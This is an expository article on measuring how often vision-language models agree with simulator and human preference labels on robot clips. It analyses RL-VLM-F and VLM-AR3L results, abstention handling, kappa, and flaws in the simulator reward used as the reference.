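# How often vision-language models agree with human and simulator preference labels on robot trajectories

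## What an agreement rate on robot clips measures

A robot can learn a task from comparisons. A person watches pairs of recordings of a robot attempting the task and picks the better one in each pair. Software turns these choices into a numerical reward, and the robot learns by trial and error to earn more of it. Since about 2023, researchers have tried replacing the person with a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video together with text and answers in text. Early attempts used OpenAI's GPT-4V and Google's Gemini.

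The natural way to check such a substitute is to measure its agreement rate, the share of pairs on which the VLM's label matches a reference label. The reference label comes from a person or is derived from a simulator's own measurements. Many papers call this rate accuracy, which treats the reference as the truth. An agreement rate of 80% can be mediocre on one set of pairs and about as good as any person could manage on another.

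### From clips to a policy

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that a robot uses to choose its actions. A clip is a recording of robot behaviour that a judge looks at. A preference label is the judge's choice of which of two clips shows the stated task done better.

*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) runs these pieces in a loop, starting with a random policy and a random reward model, the network that will learn from the preference labels to score what the robot does. The policy acts, and the program stores images of the results. It then draws random pairs of images and asks a VLM which of the two comes closer to a goal written in plain text. The program fits the reward model to the answers, uses it to re-score all the stored experience, and improves the policy against the new scores with ordinary reinforcement learning. The loop then repeats with new images. A clip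 here is a single image, so the robot's earlier actions can affect the label only through what they changed in the scene.

The step from labels to scores uses a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Write R(A) and R(B) for the total reward that the reward model assigns to clips A and B, added up over every moment of the clip. The predicted probability that a judge prefers B is then

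P(B over A) = exp(R(B)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

The probability that B is preferred depends only on the difference between the two totals: it is 50% if they are equal, 73% if B is ahead by 1, and 95% if B is ahead by 3. Training adjusts the network to make the labels it received more probable. The penalty on each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the actual label, whether that label is correct or mistaken. When B's probability is 73%, the penalty is 0.31 for a label favoring B and 1.31 for a label favoring A. Reducing the larger penalty raises A's total and lowers B's.

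The main reason to use a VLM as the labeller is to save human labour. Wang and colleagues point out that each comparison carries little information, so training needs many of them, and people do not enjoy the work. *FARPLS* (Lyu, Das and colleagues, 2024) reports a user study of labelling software in which participants with an ordinary side-by-side display took an average of 1,350 seconds to label 115 pairs, or about 12 seconds a pair. In an earlier round of interviews, one person called labelling "incredibly tedious".

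An engineer or a language model can also write the reward function as code, without a labeller, but the code usually needs access to the simulator's internal state, and for a task like folding cloth it would have to track many separate points on the fabric. A VLM needs only the images and a description of the goal. It could also score each image instead of comparing them, but Wang and colleagues prefer comparisons because raw scores can be noisy and inconsistent.

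### Oracle labels and human labels

An oracle label is a preference label that a program computes from a simulator's reward or distance measurements. The usual rule, given in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), is to add up the task reward over each clip and prefer the clip with the higher total. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses the same rule in its main experiments. *MENTOR* (2024), which labels proposed subgoals for a robot, computes most of its rewards from the straight-line distance between subgoal and goal. Oracle labels are free and always the same for a given pair, so researchers can check a VLM on as many pairs as they want.

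A human label comes from a person who looked at the clips, and it can be expected to differ from the oracle label on some of them because a computed criterion contains only what its designer put in. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) includes a sample evaluation in which a two-armed robot has to put an energy bar on a wooden tray. A run succeeds if the bar ends up on the tray and the tray is on the table, and collisions with other items do not count as failures. This rule is reasonable, but it scores a clean placement the same as one that knocks over a glass, while most people would score the clean placement higher. When Lyu and colleagues interviewed twelve labellers about how they compared clips, all twelve named either safety or efficiency as the top priority.

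Conversely, a simulator records things that nobody can see in a video, such as the exact contact force. Of the 21 people who used the ordinary display in the user study, 14 ignored contact force and 18 ignored power usage. A VLM that looks at the same video also lacks this information, so if the simulator's reward depends on force, the VLM will be marked wrong for something the images do not contain.

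The best available measurement of the difference between progress and preference comes from real robots. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) had evaluators at many sites run two unidentified policies on the same task, score the partial success of each, and then state which they preferred. In 11% of these comparisons, the evaluator either had a clear preference despite equal scores or preferred the policy with the lower score. In one case, both policies finished the job of moving a computer mouse, but one did it at the first attempt while the other seemed to drop the mouse too early and had to pick it up again. The same person made both judgments, so the 11% reflects the difference between how far a policy got and which policy was better, not differences in eyesight or taste between evaluators. A simulator reward that tracks only progress would presumably miss the same things.

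If 11% stands in for how often an oracle and a person disagree, a VLM that agrees with the oracle on 90% of pairs could agree with the person on anywhere from 79% to 99%. Agreement is 99% if the person also disagrees with the oracle on every pair where the VLM does, because the VLM and the person then differ on only the remaining 1% of pairs. It is 79% if the person agrees with the oracle on all of those pairs, because the 10% and the 11% then add up to 21% disagreement.

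Some evidence suggests that the choice of reference also matters for training. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* compared methods once with human labels and once with scripted ones. Most methods performed similarly with both, but one competing method did significantly worse with scripted labels, and the paper concludes that the two kinds of label should not be treated as interchangeable. This evidence comes from one method in one comparison, though the paper cites an earlier study that reached the same conclusion.

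### Ranking finished policies and training new ones

People use preference labels to rank finished policies by quality or to train a new policy. An agreement rate that is ample for ranking may not be enough for training.

For ranking, a judge compares clips from different policies over many tasks, and the Bradley-Terry formula is fitted to its labels with one strength number for each policy instead of a reward network. Random label errors, meaning errors that fall on all pairs alike, usually don't change the ranking. If the better of two policies should win 70% of the pairs and the judge is right 75% of the time, the better policy will appear to win 0.70 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 60% of them. Its lead is halved, but on 100 pairs the worse policy would come out ahead only about 2% of the time. With enough pairs, any judge that makes only random errors and is right more than half the time will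 rank the policies correctly.

Systematic errors recur on the same kind of behaviour, so they do not average out. If a judge always favours fast, confident-looking motion, a policy that moves fast but misses will rise in the ranking, and collecting more pairs will only make the wrong order look more certain.

In *RobotArena ∞*, Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ranked six robot policies in simulation from 8,749 comparisons by crowdworkers. Separately, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the robot's progress in each recording from 0 to 100, using the frames and the simulator's data on object and robot positions. The two rankings matched exactly, which the paper describes as perfect agreement between automated and human evaluation, but this agreement is only about the order of the six policies. The VLM never chose between two clips, so the result doesn't measure how often it agrees with people on individual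 pairs. A judge who got a quarter of all pairs wrong at random could well have produced the same ranking.

Ranking policies can also take few comparisons. Atreya and colleagues got a good ranking of seven policies from about 100 human comparisons. They checked it against what they call an oracle ranking, which came from people's progress scores on 4,284 robot runs, not from a simulator.

Label errors can do more harm in training, at least in principle, because the reward model learns from labels on particular behaviours and the policy then drifts towards whatever the reward model overrates. Experiments are needed to find out how much a given error rate harms the finished policy, because an agreement rate does not measure this.

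### Pairs on which the model declines to choose

Most studies let the VLM abstain by answering that it has no preference. Suppose a VLM judges 100 pairs, gets 60 right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 20. Its agreement rate is 60% if abstentions count as misses. It is 75% if the study drops them, since 60 of the remaining 80 answers were right. It is 70% if each abstention earns half a point, which is the expected score if a coin toss decided those pairs.

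A second VLM that answers all 100 pairs and gets 75 right scores 75% under every rule. Dropping the abstentions gives both models the same score, although the first labeled 80 pairs and the second labeled 100.

Dropping the pairs on which the VLM abstains is defensible when the purpose is training. Wang and colleagues discard every pair for which the VLM reports no discernible difference, so the 75% is the agreement rate for the labels used to train the reward model. It overstates how well the VLM can judge clips, because a model can raise the figure by abstaining on close pairs. A study that reports agreement only on the labelled pairs should also report the abstention rate.

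Studies handle ties in different ways. *MENTOR* keeps a pair in the training data when a human annotator cannot tell which option is better, and labels it 0.5, which pulls the two scores together. Jangir and colleagues record ties between policies but leave them out of the ranking. In the standard Bradley-Terry ranking that Atreya and colleagues use for comparison, a tie typically counts as half a win and half a loss.

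The reference can have the same problem. A person may call two clips equal, but their total simulator rewards will rarely be identical, so an oracle labels one clip as better even when the progress gap (the difference in true task progress between the clips) is too small for anyone to see. Abstaining is the sensible answer on such a pair, but it counts as a miss under the strictest counting rule.

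### Agreement beyond chance

With two possible answers, a coin gets 50%. Cohen's kappa is a measure that corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two judges would match if each gave their usual mix of answers but ignored the clips. At 80% agreement with chance at 50%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6, meaning the judge achieved six tenths of the possible improvement over chance. At 60% agreement with the same chance rate, kappa is only 0.2, which better reflects that the model is just ten points above chance.

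The same 80% agreement is usually further above chance when there are more answers to choose from. *STRIDE* (2026), a benchmark about the movement of crowds, reports that annotators agreed with its answers on 80% of questions, with a kappa of 0.730. These figures imply chance agreement of about 26%, close to the 25% expected for questions with four equally common answers.

Chance agreement can also be much higher than 50%. If two judges each answer "the second clip" on 90% of pairs without looking, they will agree 82% of the time, and an observed agreement of 85% then gives a kappa of only about 0.17. In *CANINE* (2026), a study of a robot guide dog, groups of four people compared descriptions of camera frames written by VLMs with descriptions written by humans, so they judged text rather than robot clips. Where they had a clear preference, they were unanimous on 82% to 85% of frames, but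 Fleiss's kappa, which extends kappa to more than two judges, was only 0.32 to 0.55. High raw agreement with a modest kappa usually means that one answer was far more common than the other, which may be what happened here.

Randomizing the order of the two robot clips in each pair is a simple precaution against position bias. The better clip then comes first in about half the pairs, so a VLM that always picks the first clip scores about 50%.

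### The ceiling set by human disagreement

People's inconsistency limits how closely any judge can be expected to match them. In a simple model, people share an underlying judgment about which clip is better, each person matches it 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Two people agree when both are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so they agree on 82% of pairs. A VLM that is as reliable as a person, with independent errors, will also agree with one person on 82% of pairs. Treating that agreement rate as accuracy would put the VLM's error rate at 18%, when it is actually 10%.

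If three people label each pair, their majority vote is right on 97.2% of pairs, and the same VLM matches it on about 88% (0.9 × 0.972 plus 0.1 × 0.028). That is nearly six points higher than its agreement with one person, although the model hasn't changed. A flawless VLM would match a single person on 90% of pairs and the majority on 97%, so expected agreement in a study with one labeller per pair cannot exceed 90% unless the model makes the same mistakes as the labeller.

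A person and a VLM can both miss a small collision in a grainy video, and each shared oversight counts as agreement. In the extreme case, if a person mislabels 10% of pairs, a model that made exactly the same errors would agree with that person on every pair and still be wrong on 10% of them.

It is also an assumption that labellers share an underlying judgment. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024), which compares a plain majority vote with a weighted way of combining labels, explicitly assumes that most users have a common understanding of the desired behaviour. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) instead treats differences in people's choices among a robot's possible actions as genuine preferences in its own data, and checks label quality by asking the same person again. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* suggests that the crowd-sourced labels it tested may mix several distinct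 preferences. If so, a majority vote gives the view of the largest group, and some of the VLM's apparent errors are pairs on which another labeller would have agreed with it.

Few studies have directly measured the ceiling for robot clips. *AlignDiff* (2023) asked three annotators to compare 100 pairs of videos of simulated robots on separate attributes, and counted agreement only when all three gave the same answer, leaving out cases judged equivalent. Agreement was high on every attribute except how humanlike the movement looked. Requiring all three to agree is a strict test, since three people who are each right 90% of the time would all agree on only 73% of pairs. But the annotators had detailed guidelines, and judging which robot is faster is easier than judging which one did the job better.

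Lyu and colleagues measured how often people agree with their own earlier labels by including ten repeated pairs in each person's session. People using the ordinary display gave the same label 79% of the time. With an interface that highlighted key moments and unusual features, the figure was 89%. Unless standards drift during the session, people on average cannot agree with each other more often than they agree with themselves, so two people using the ordinary display would probably have agreed on no more than about 79% of these pairs. The clips were hard to separate because every one showed a successful pick-and-place, which left the labellers weighing things like smoothness and speed. Pairs in which one robot succeeds and the other fails should produce far more agreement.

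Ratings of robot navigation show the same pattern. In *A Graph Neural Network to Model Disruption in Human-Aware Robot Navigation* (2021), four people rated scenes of a robot moving near humans, and each rated 200 of the scenes twice. On one of the two questions, the raters' consistency with themselves was "almost perfect" on a standard scale for kappa. Agreement between raters was mostly one level lower, "substantial", and only "moderate" for one pair.

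Figures for how often two people pick the same video are easier to find outside robotics. *Boosting Text-to-Video Generative Model with MLLMs Feedback* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4V on judging how well computer-generated videos fit their text prompts. GPT-4V matched the human labels 69.65% of the time. The paper compared this with an agreement rate of about 70% between qualified human annotators and concluded that GPT-4V is a reliable annotator. But the 70% comes from earlier studies, not from people relabelling the same videos, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4V matched these labels as often as another person would have. It would be an even worse guide to robot clips, because whether a gripper is holding a cup is much less a matter of opinion than whether a video fits its prompt. Treating 70% as the highest rate a model could reach on robot clips would mean excusing many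 clear mistakes.

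## How RL-VLM-F compared model labels with the simulator's reward

Several groups had already tried to get rewards from pretrained models in 2023. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) gave the language model Llama 2 pairs of text messages from the dungeon game NetHack and asked which was better. An agent that learned only from the resulting reward reached a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning of Robotic Manipulations via Feedback from Large Language Models* (Chu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) had a language model rate each of a simulated robot's moves as good or bad, based on a written description of the scene. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) used images. Its reward was the similarity between an image of the scene and a sentence describing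 the goal, computed by CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions.

In February 2024 Wang and colleagues combined the two approaches by having a model compare images. Text descriptions, like rewards written as code, need the simulator's internal state and work poorly for cloth. Similarity scores need only images, but in the RL-VLM-F experiments they were good enough to solve only the easiest task. In July 2025, *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* listed prompting a VLM for preference labels among the existing ways to obtain a reward. Later studies also followed Wang and colleagues' method of checking labels, which computes the right answer from the simulator's reward and sorts the pairs by how much the two images differ in progress.

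### Two images, a written comparison and a label

The VLM answers two prompts for each pair. The first contains both images and asks what each one shows and whether they differ in how well they achieve the goal. The VLM replies in free text. The second prompt omits the images, repeats the questions along with the VLM's reply, and asks for a single number: 0 if the first image better achieves the goal, 1 if the second does, and -1 if the reply expresses uncertainty or there is no difference.

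Because the label is based only on the written comparison, the second step cannot recover a detail the VLM leaves out, such as one drawer being slightly open. The VLM's answer is also -1 both when it correctly reports that two drawers are closed and when it cannot make out the drawers, and the program discards the pair in either case.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the written comparison helps by asking the model for the label directly on four tasks. The resulting policies were worse on three of them. This is some evidence that writing the comparison first helps, but they measured the effect on the trained policies, so we don't know how many labels the extra step corrected.

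The prompts differ between tasks only in a short phrase that states the goal, such as "to open the drawer". The program draws both images at random from the same store, which guards against position bias.

The seven tasks come from three collections of simulated environments. CartPole is a standard task from OpenAI Gym. Open Drawer, Soccer and Sweep Into come from Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm. The other three come from SoftGym, which simulates cloth, rope and liquids.

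| Task | Goal | VLM | Maximum queries | Measure of policy quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Keep a pole upright on a moving cart | Gemini-Pro | 10,000 | Total reward |
| Open Drawer | Pull out a drawer | Gemini-Pro | 20,000 | Success rate |
| Soccer | Push a ball into a goal | Gemini-Pro | 20,000 | Success rate |
| Sweep Into | Sweep a cube into a hole in the table | Gemini-Pro | 20,000 | Success rate |
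| Fold Cloth | Fold a cloth diagonally | GPT-4V | 500 | Total reward |
| Straighten Rope | Straighten a rope | Gemini-Pro | 12,000 | Total reward |
| Pass Water | Move a glass of water to a target without spilling | Gemini-Pro | 12,000 | Total reward |

At about 12 seconds a pair, the pace of the people in the FARPLS study, 20,000 comparisons would take one person some 67 hours.

Fold Cloth is the exception because Gemini-Pro did poorly on it. GPT-4V produced a much better policy there, and Wang and colleagues tentatively attribute the difference to the complex appearance of cloth. Their OpenAI quota was too small to run GPT-4V on every task, and it also explains the limit of 500 queries. The paper therefore compares the two models directly on only one task, and it compares the resulting policies rather than the labels.

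### What the model could see

The images were easier to judge than ordinary robot footage. In the three Meta-World tasks, Wang and colleagues made the simulated robot transparent to focus the VLM on the drawer, ball or cube. They also moved the camera to put the target object near the center of the picture, and started the gripper close to the object. On a real robot, software would have to edit the arm out of each image. Any agreement they found in Meta-World was therefore measured on unobstructed views of the object. Robometer's test on real recordings, discussed later, includes their method as a baseline.

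A single image also leaves out motion. In CartPole, it shows the angle of the pole but not how fast the pole is falling, so a pole that is briefly upright as it falls looks as good as a balanced one. The simulator gives this speed to the policy but not to the VLM. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the general limitation by restricting the method to tasks where an image, or a sequence of images, is enough to tell how good a state is.

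### Agreement rises with the progress gap

To test agreement, Wang and colleagues computed an oracle label for each pair from the environment's reward function. They then sorted the pairs into ten bins by the difference in progress within each pair. Progress is how far the drawer is open in Open Drawer, and how close the ball or cube is to its destination in Soccer and Sweep Into. For each bin, they plotted how often the VLM was right, was wrong, or abstained.

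In all seven tasks, correct labels generally became more common as the gap grew, while errors and abstentions became rarer. The pattern was clearest in CartPole, Open Drawer and Soccer. The paper shows these results as bars, without percentages.

The paper states that correct labels outnumbered incorrect ones in every task, but this could be true of a model that made many mistakes. If a model got 45% of pairs right, got 35% wrong and abstained on the rest, only 56% of its usable labels would be correct. In slides for the 2024 conference where they presented the work, Wang and colleagues made the stronger claim that VLMs "closely match ground truth preferences on many tasks". The slides and the project page also say that VLMs, like humans, find similar images harder to compare. That is plausible, but the test had no human labellers, so it cannot show whether a person would have made fewer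 mistakes on the same close pairs.

The bins mainly show that the agreement rate for a task depends heavily on which pairs are tested. Suppose a VLM is right on 60% of pairs with a small gap and 95% of pairs with a large one. The same model would have an overall rate of 67% if 80% of the test pairs had a small gap, and 88% if 80% had a large gap. Early in training, many pairs are likely to have a small gap, since a random policy rarely gets a drawer far open. A test set that mixes failed and successful attempts evenly would then overstate the accuracy of the labels the model gives during training.

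Mistakes on close pairs are also the least harmful kind, at least if they are random. If a VLM more or less guesses between two nearly identical images, its contradictory labels keep their scores close together, as they should be. But if the guesses consistently tend to favor, for example, the brighter image, they push the scores apart. A bar chart of error rates cannot reveal this bias, because it shows how many labels in each bin were wrong but not whether they were wrong in the same direction.

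The learned rewards do show some noise. Wang and colleagues plotted the learned reward along an expert run in each Meta-World task. The robot progresses steadily in these runs, so a good reward should rise throughout. The learned rewards tended upwards but dipped many times. Unreliable labels on close pairs are one likely cause, since neighbouring moments in such a run differ very little in progress, but the paper doesn't test this.

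In all seven tasks, policies trained on the VLM's comparisons beat policies trained on its scores, for which it rated single images from 0 to 1. In Open Drawer, the reward model trained on scores gave zero throughout the expert run, even as the drawer opened. Wang and colleagues think it learned to do this because the VLM had scored most training images 0. A VLM may be able to identify which of two drawers is further open even if it can't rate how open a single drawer is.

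### The policies matched those trained on oracle labels in most tasks

For an agreement study, the most important comparison is between policies that learned from VLM labels and policies that learned from oracle labels. Wang and colleagues kept the policy-training settings the same, changed only the source of the reward, and averaged the results over five runs. They expected the oracle labels to set an upper limit on performance, but the policies that learned from VLM labels matched or beat the oracle-label policies in six of the seven tasks, all except Fold Cloth.

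So in these tasks, labels with a noticeable number of errors could replace error-free ones. Part of the reason is probably that six of the tasks allowed at least 10,000 queries, which helps the reward model average out random mistakes. Fold Cloth allowed only 500, but it also had the most complicated images and was the only task that used GPT-4V, so this experiment can't show how much of the shortfall came from having fewer queries.

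The six-of-seven result combines two kinds of score, shown in the last column of the table above, which affects how to interpret it. In the Meta-World tasks, policies are scored on success, which the benchmark defines separately from the reward. In the other four, they are scored on the environment's total reward. The same reward produced the oracle labels, so policies trained on those labels had an advantage. Matching them in three of the four tasks is a good result for the VLM, because its labels were based on a sentence describing the goal. But if the reward did not reflect the goal in one of those tasks, the scores would not reveal it.

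### Sweep Into, where the VLM labels did better

In Sweep Into, policies trained on VLM labels had a higher success rate than those trained on oracle labels. This is strange if the oracle labels are always correct, since any VLM label that differed from them would be a mistake.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the reward function is the cause. It includes a term for grasping the cube, although the robot can push the cube into the hole without grasping it. Their prompt gave the goal as "to minimize the distance between the green cube and the hole" and did not mention grasping.

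Meta-World's history makes this plausible. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas et al., 2025) describes two generations of Meta-World's reward functions. Meta-World's developers based the first on a reward for picking up an object and placing it behind a wall, deleting the steps that other tasks did not need. For the second, they wrote mostly separate functions for the 50 tasks. These still contain a lot of information about what McLean et al. call bottleneck states, such as an object being held in the gripper.

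These reward functions can still work well for training. The second generation was designed partly so that a standard learning algorithm could reach a high success rate on each task within 20 million steps, and McLean and colleagues report a rate of about 90% on at least 45 of the 50 tasks. Rewarding a grasp can help a robot that would otherwise take a long time to make any progress. But the same reward can be misleading when it is used to decide which of two snapshots is better.

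Suppose a reward gives up to 6 points for bringing the cube close to the hole and 4 points for holding it. In image A, the robot holds the cube far from the hole and scores 2 + 4 = 6. In image B, the robot pushes the cube without gripping it, but the cube is much closer to the hole, and the score is 4 + 0 = 4. The oracle label favors A. Anyone told to get the cube near the hole would choose B, and so would a VLM that followed its prompt, but the agreement test would count the VLM's choice as a mistake.

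Turning rewards into labels can also magnify small reward terms, because a label records only which image scored higher. Two images that score 5.0 and 5.1 get the same oracle label as two that score 1 and 10. A bonus of 0.1 stays small in ordinary reinforcement learning, which uses the scores themselves, but it determines the label for every pair of images in which the cube is in the same place.

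The transparent robot makes this worse. Two Meta-World images may show the cube in the same spot while the invisible gripper is near it in one and far away in the other. A reward that counts the gripper's position will be higher for one of them, but the VLM receives two nearly identical images. These pairs fall in the bin with the smallest progress gap because the bins depend on the cube's distance from the hole, while the oracle labels depend on the full reward. Some of the poor agreement in the lowest bins may therefore come from the reference labels rather than from any difficulty the VLM has with similar images, but the bar charts don't show how much.

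### How strong the evidence against the reward is

Wang and colleagues only suspect this explanation, and the paper doesn't report a direct test of it. Such a test would remove the grasping term from the reward, compute new oracle labels and train again. If the new policies performed as well as those trained on VLM labels, that would show that the grasping term caused the gap.

One of the paper's own results also fits poorly with the suspicion that the VLM labels outperformed the oracle's because they captured the true goal better. Along the expert runs, the learned reward peaked at the point of greatest progress in Open Drawer and Soccer, but not in Sweep Into. If the VLM labels had captured the goal better, one would expect the reward learned from them to peak when the cube got to the hole. This does not refute the suspicion, because a reward can peak in the wrong place and still lead a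 policy to success most of the time. It does suggest that the VLM's reward for this task was also flawed, and that the oracle's may simply have been worse.

Other factors could also explain the gap. The VLM could abstain on near-ties, which the oracle could almost never do. If the reward model trained on oracle labels also used images without the robot, labels that depended on the gripper would have been effectively random noise in its training data. In that case, the grasping term hurt the results because the images hid the gripper, and showing the robot might have closed the gap. With only five runs per method, some of the difference could also be luck.

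### Using a reward as the standard of correctness

Although the cause is unsettled, Sweep Into shows that an agreement rate against a simulator's reward can understate how well a VLM judges the task. But the reward doesn't explain every disagreement. In the other six tasks, the oracle labels did at least as well as the VLM's, and in one of them they did clearly better. A suspicious term in one task's reward function also doesn't explain errors in Fold Cloth.

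The simulator's reward can also change without anyone noticing. According to McLean and colleagues, Meta-World's second set of rewards at some point overwrote the first, and researchers kept comparing results across the two. One method, PaCo, had a success rate of 26.2% on a set of ten tasks with the first version and 73.6% with the second. That comparison didn't involve preference labels, but two formulas that lead to such different training results would presumably also rank some pairs of images differently. The first version also tracked whether the gripper had already closed on the object, so its value could depend on something that happened before the image was taken. A study that reports agreement with "the Meta-World reward" should therefore specify which version it used.

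A simpler reference for tasks like these is how far the drawer is open or how far the cube is from the hole, which Wang and colleagues had already computed to sort their pairs. Labels based on these distances would not reward a needless grasp, but they would have other flaws. For example, a ball that has rolled just past the goalpost is very close to the goal, but the robot will have to bring it back around before it can score. A ball further away with a clear path may be in a better position.

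The bins partly solve this problem. When one image shows the cube at its starting point and the other shows it in the hole, a bonus for grasping will rarely reverse the order, so the reward, the distance and a human observer should almost always agree. If a VLM disagrees with them on such a pair, the VLM is almost certainly wrong. If it disagrees with the reward on a pair with a small gap, someone would have to look at the images to tell which was wrong.

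## How agreement differed between models and tasks in VLM-AR3L

Wang and colleagues used one model per task, except for Fold Cloth, so their charts can't show how much agreement depends on the model. In *VLM-AR3L*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the same image pairs to eight VLMs and counted how often each matched a reference label. They used six of the seven RL-VLM-F tasks, leaving out Fold Cloth, and added four from the computer game Minecraft. Each clip is again a single image, because they consider VLMs less reliable on longer clips of complex scenes.

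### An unexplained set of reference labels

Each task has 100 pairs. In 50 of them, the second image improves on the first. In the other 50, either the first image is better or nobody could tell the two apart. A model that always gives the same answer therefore scores exactly 50%.

Chen and colleagues call their reference labels "pseudo" ground truth, which in machine learning usually means that a program assigned them. They don't explain what produced the labels, and they report no human check. The obvious guess is that the labels came from the simulator's reward, which Wang and colleagues used, since the paper prints a reward formula for every task. If that is right, the Sweep Into labels would have the flaw that Wang and colleagues suspected in their own oracle labels, because the formula for that task gives 2 points for grasping the cube.

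The paper doesn't report the progress gaps either. It says the researchers "curate" the pairs, so they may have chosen ones with a clear difference, which would raise every model's score.

Possible errors in the reference labels matter less for comparing models than for judging each model's score. If 10% of the labels were wrong at random, a model that was right on 90% of the pairs would score 82%, and one that was right on 60% would score 58%. The gap would shrink from 30 points to 24, but the order would stay the same. Systematic errors would be worse, since they would favour any model that made the same errors.

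The test counts "unsure" as a vote that the second image is no better, so a model that abstains equally often on both halves of the set earns half a point per abstention on average. Chen and colleagues also count "unsure" this way when they train a second reward network, which compares the current image with an earlier one. RL-VLM-F would have discarded the pairs on which the VLM abstained.

### Results on the robot and control tasks

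The table shows the percentage of the 100 pairs on which each model matched the reference. It includes CLIP, the picture-and-caption model used for the earlier similarity rewards, for comparison.

| Model | CartPole | Straighten Rope | Pass Water | Soccer | Sweep Into | Open Drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 91 | 82 | 70 | 87 | 87 | 84 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 66 | 81 | 65 | 60 | 81 | 65 |
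| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 53 | 61 | 73 | 65 | 79 | 56 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50 | 76 | 70 | 55 | 52 | 67 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 56 | 67 | 62 | 52 | 69 | 54 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| Gemma-3-12b | 52 | 51 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 32 | 61 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| CLIP | 67 | 54 | 48 | 56 | 47 | 7 |

Gemini-2.0-Flash has the highest agreement on five of the six tasks. The paper reports its agreement as "over 70%" on every task, but the figure for Pass Water is exactly 70%.

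Scores of exactly 50% are suspiciously common. DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny got this score on five tasks, and Gemma-3-12b and InternVL2.5-8B each got it on four, but a model guessing at random would get exactly 50 of 100 pairs right only about 8% of the time. These models almost certainly gave nearly every pair the same label, though it's impossible to tell from the scores which label it was or whether the model was abstaining. Small size can't fully explain this, because Gemma-3-12b has about 12 billion parameters, roughly three times as many as Phi-3.5-Vision, which did better on all six tasks.

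CLIP scored 7% on Open Drawer, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. This is an extreme case of systematic error. CLIP distinguished the images very well but ranked them backwards, so reversing its answers would give the highest score on that task. A policy trained on CLIP's labels would presumably learn to keep the drawer closed.

### Which differences are larger than the sampling error

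With 100 pairs, the standard error of an agreement rate p is √(p(1 − p)/100). At 70% agreement, the standard error is 4.6 points, so the 95% interval is about ±9 points, from 61% to 79%. At 91%, the interval is about ±6 points.

The margin of error is wider for a difference between two models, about 13 points if both are near 70% and their errors are independent. Because the models judged the same pairs, a more sensitive test would use only the pairs that one model got right and the other got wrong. That test requires the individual answers, and the paper gives only totals.

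By this standard, Gemini-2.0-Flash clearly beat GPT-4.1-nano on CartPole, Soccer and Open Drawer, by 19 to 27 points. Its leads of 1 point on Straighten Rope, 5 on Pass Water and 6 on Sweep Into could easily be due to chance. The paper describes GPT-4.1-nano as having "noticeably lower accuracy across most tasks", but the results clearly support this for only half of the robot and control tasks.

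MiniCPM-o-2.6 scored highest on Pass Water, at 73%, but its lead over Gemini-2.0-Flash could be due to chance. The evidence for MiniCPM would be strongest if it had got every pair right that Gemini did, plus three more. Even then, if two equally good models differed on only three pairs, one of them would get all three right a quarter of the time. The difference between any two of the top five scores, which range from 62% to 73%, could also be due to chance.

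The order of the models changed by task. Qwen2.5-VL-7B beat MiniCPM-o-2.6 by 15 points on Straighten Rope but lost to it by 27 on Sweep Into. Both gaps are larger than the margin of about 13 points, though the first only barely. Over all 600 pairs, average agreement was 83.5% for Gemini-2.0-Flash, 69.7% for GPT-4.1-nano, 64.5% for MiniCPM-o-2.6, 61.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 60.0% for Phi-3.5-Vision. Gemini's lead is well outside the margin, but the gaps between neighbouring models among the other four are too small to be sure of their order.

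An average over all ten tasks would make Phi-3.5-Vision look like a better judge of robots than it was, because it would include the Minecraft tasks, which involve no robot. Phi-3.5-Vision scored 90% on both milking a cow and shearing a sheep, ahead of Gemini-2.0-Flash at 78% and 80%. DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny scored 85% on fighting a spider, although it was useless on nearly all the robot and control tasks.

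### The prompt can matter as much as the model

Chen and colleagues also tried several prompts on four of the models. In one, they asked the model directly which image is better. In another, which is close to the RL-VLM-F procedure, they had the model describe both images and compare them before giving a label. Each cell below shows the percentage for the direct prompt first and the describe-first prompt second.

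| Model | Average of six tasks | Pass Water | Soccer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 79.2 / 83.8 | 58 / 70 | 73 / 87 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 55.3 / 69.7 | 49 / 65 | 84 / 60 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 53.5 / 63.5 | 44 / 73 | 53 / 63 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 58.5 / 52.5 | 62 / 56 | 51 / 45 |

Wang and colleagues had measured only how the written comparison affected policies. In VLM-AR3L, it improved three models' labels by an average of 5 to 14 points and appears to have made the fourth's worse. GPT-4.1-nano gained 31 points on both Straighten Rope and Sweep Into but lost 24 on Soccer, a drop nearly as large as Gemini's lead on that task.

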